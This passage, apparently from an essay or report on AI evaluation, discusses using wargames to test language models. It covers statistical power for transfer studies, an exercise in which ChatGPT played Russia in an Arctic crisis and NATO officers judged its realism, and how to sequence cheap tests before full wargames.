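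There may be no studies that test the same models in a wargame and then in real negotiations, agent work or advice to people. Such a study would rate models in a wargame and publish predictions for each before the real task began, as *GENSTRAT* did for its new games. The models could then negotiate with paid participants over real money. The study would need about 20 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.6 between the wargame and negotiation results.

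General ability alone could produce that correlation, so the wargame would also have to predict better than an average of cheap benchmark scores. If the correlation were 0.3 after controlling for general ability, the study would need about 86 models.

Testing whether an interaction transfers outside the wargame would take fewer models. Suppose a planning aid helps a model in a wargame only when the model can send messages. An experimenter could have the same model negotiate with people, give it the aid in half of the negotiations, and restrict half of each group to numerical offers. If the aid again helped only when the two sides could talk, that would show the interaction also holds outside the game. One model is enough to start, though the test needs hundreds of negotiations.

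### An AI plays Russia

Experts can also check realism by judging whether an AI player behaves like the government it represents. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes one such exercise, which George Mason University's National Security Institute ran in November 2025. ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia in a crisis over a Russian drilling platform in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. Fifteen defence attachés and senior officers from twelve NATO countries played the alliance for five turns. Afterwards, they and four outside experts on Russia assessed the AI's play.

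The attachés and experts could judge how closely the AI's moves resembled Russian conduct. When Norway tried to board the platform, the AI blocked the approach with armed coast guard ships, protested to the UN, banned some oil exports and staged footage that made the boarding look like aggression. The attachés recognised this mixture of deniable pressure and legal argument. They and the experts also noticed that the AI mistakenly offered Poland better terms on gas shipments, which Russia doesn't make, and that it never used nuclear threats or direct contact between heads of state. The experts found it more measured than the Kremlin.

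They had much less evidence when they tried to work out why the AI played this way. Its short rationales mostly described what a move achieved, without explaining why it had rejected the alternatives. Wolfe says the AI was probably cautious because its instructions penalised escalation and because language models learn from text that favours reasoned consensus. Replaying the saved turns without the penalty would help show how much each cause mattered. In Payne's tournament, the scoring rule rewarded escalation, and nearly every game reached the nuclear level. Different models played in that tournament, but the contrast is a reason to suspect the instructions first.

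A single exercise also can't show how often the AI would behave this way. A model that makes nuclear threats in half of its games has an even chance of making none in a single game. Wolfe concludes that the AI was good at creating the kind of difficult choices a human opposing team would, but no human team played Russia for comparison. Finally, experts judge whether a move is plausible by comparing it with what Russia has done before, so their judgment is weaker evidence about what Russia would do next.

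### Which test to run first

Slater and colleagues recommend starting with simple tasks and adding one demand at a time, because success in a realistic task is hard to attribute to any particular capability. For a model that plays Diplomacy, a tester would first check whether it can write valid orders, find a good plan in a saved position, and work out what a neighbour wants. These tests are cheap, and they catch failures that would later look like bad strategy. However, testers shouldn't use them to decide which models go on to the next stage, since GPT-5 would have done badly in such a selection.

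If the tester suspects a particular interaction between capabilities, the next step is a small game. For example, Germany and Italy could negotiate over the attack on Marseilles for two turns, with or without messages and with or without a sound plan for Germany. Because the game is small, the tester can run it thousands of times, and can later make it more realistic by adding France or more turns.

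Building up in this way is limited because testers add only the demands they have thought of. Nobody would have designed a test for Cicero's habit of falling silent before an attack, which depended on three of its parts at once. Ten capabilities form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. At $160 per pair, testing all the pairs in one small game would cost about $7,200, and the game might be too short for the important effects to appear.

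A full wargame is worth its cost for finding effects like that one, which takes far fewer games than measuring an interaction. To have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour at least once, a tester needs 14 games if it occurs in a fifth of games, and 59 if it occurs in one in twenty. At $12.50 each, 59 games cost about $740. Someone still has to read the transcripts closely enough to notice the behaviour.

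A tester may also need a wargame when an effect takes many turns to develop, as a reputation does, or when the AI system is meant to be used in wargames. For example, an army that wants an AI opponent for training exercises learns little about whether its officers will find the opponent useful by testing it on puzzles.

After a wargame produces a surprise, a simpler test can help explain it. In the Arctic exercise, the AI declared a "Scientific Safety Zone" around the platform and cited a 1974 convention on safety at sea. The Latvian attaché pointed out that the convention doesn't provide for such zones. Wolfe lists the citation among the AI's factual errors, but counts an invented legal claim, apparently the same one, among its successes because the NATO players had to debate how to answer it. The AI may have been bluffing, or it may have misremembered the convention and benefited from the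 mistake. Asking the same model about the convention many times in separate conversations would have cost a few cents. If it had usually described the convention correctly, a bluff would be the likelier explanation.
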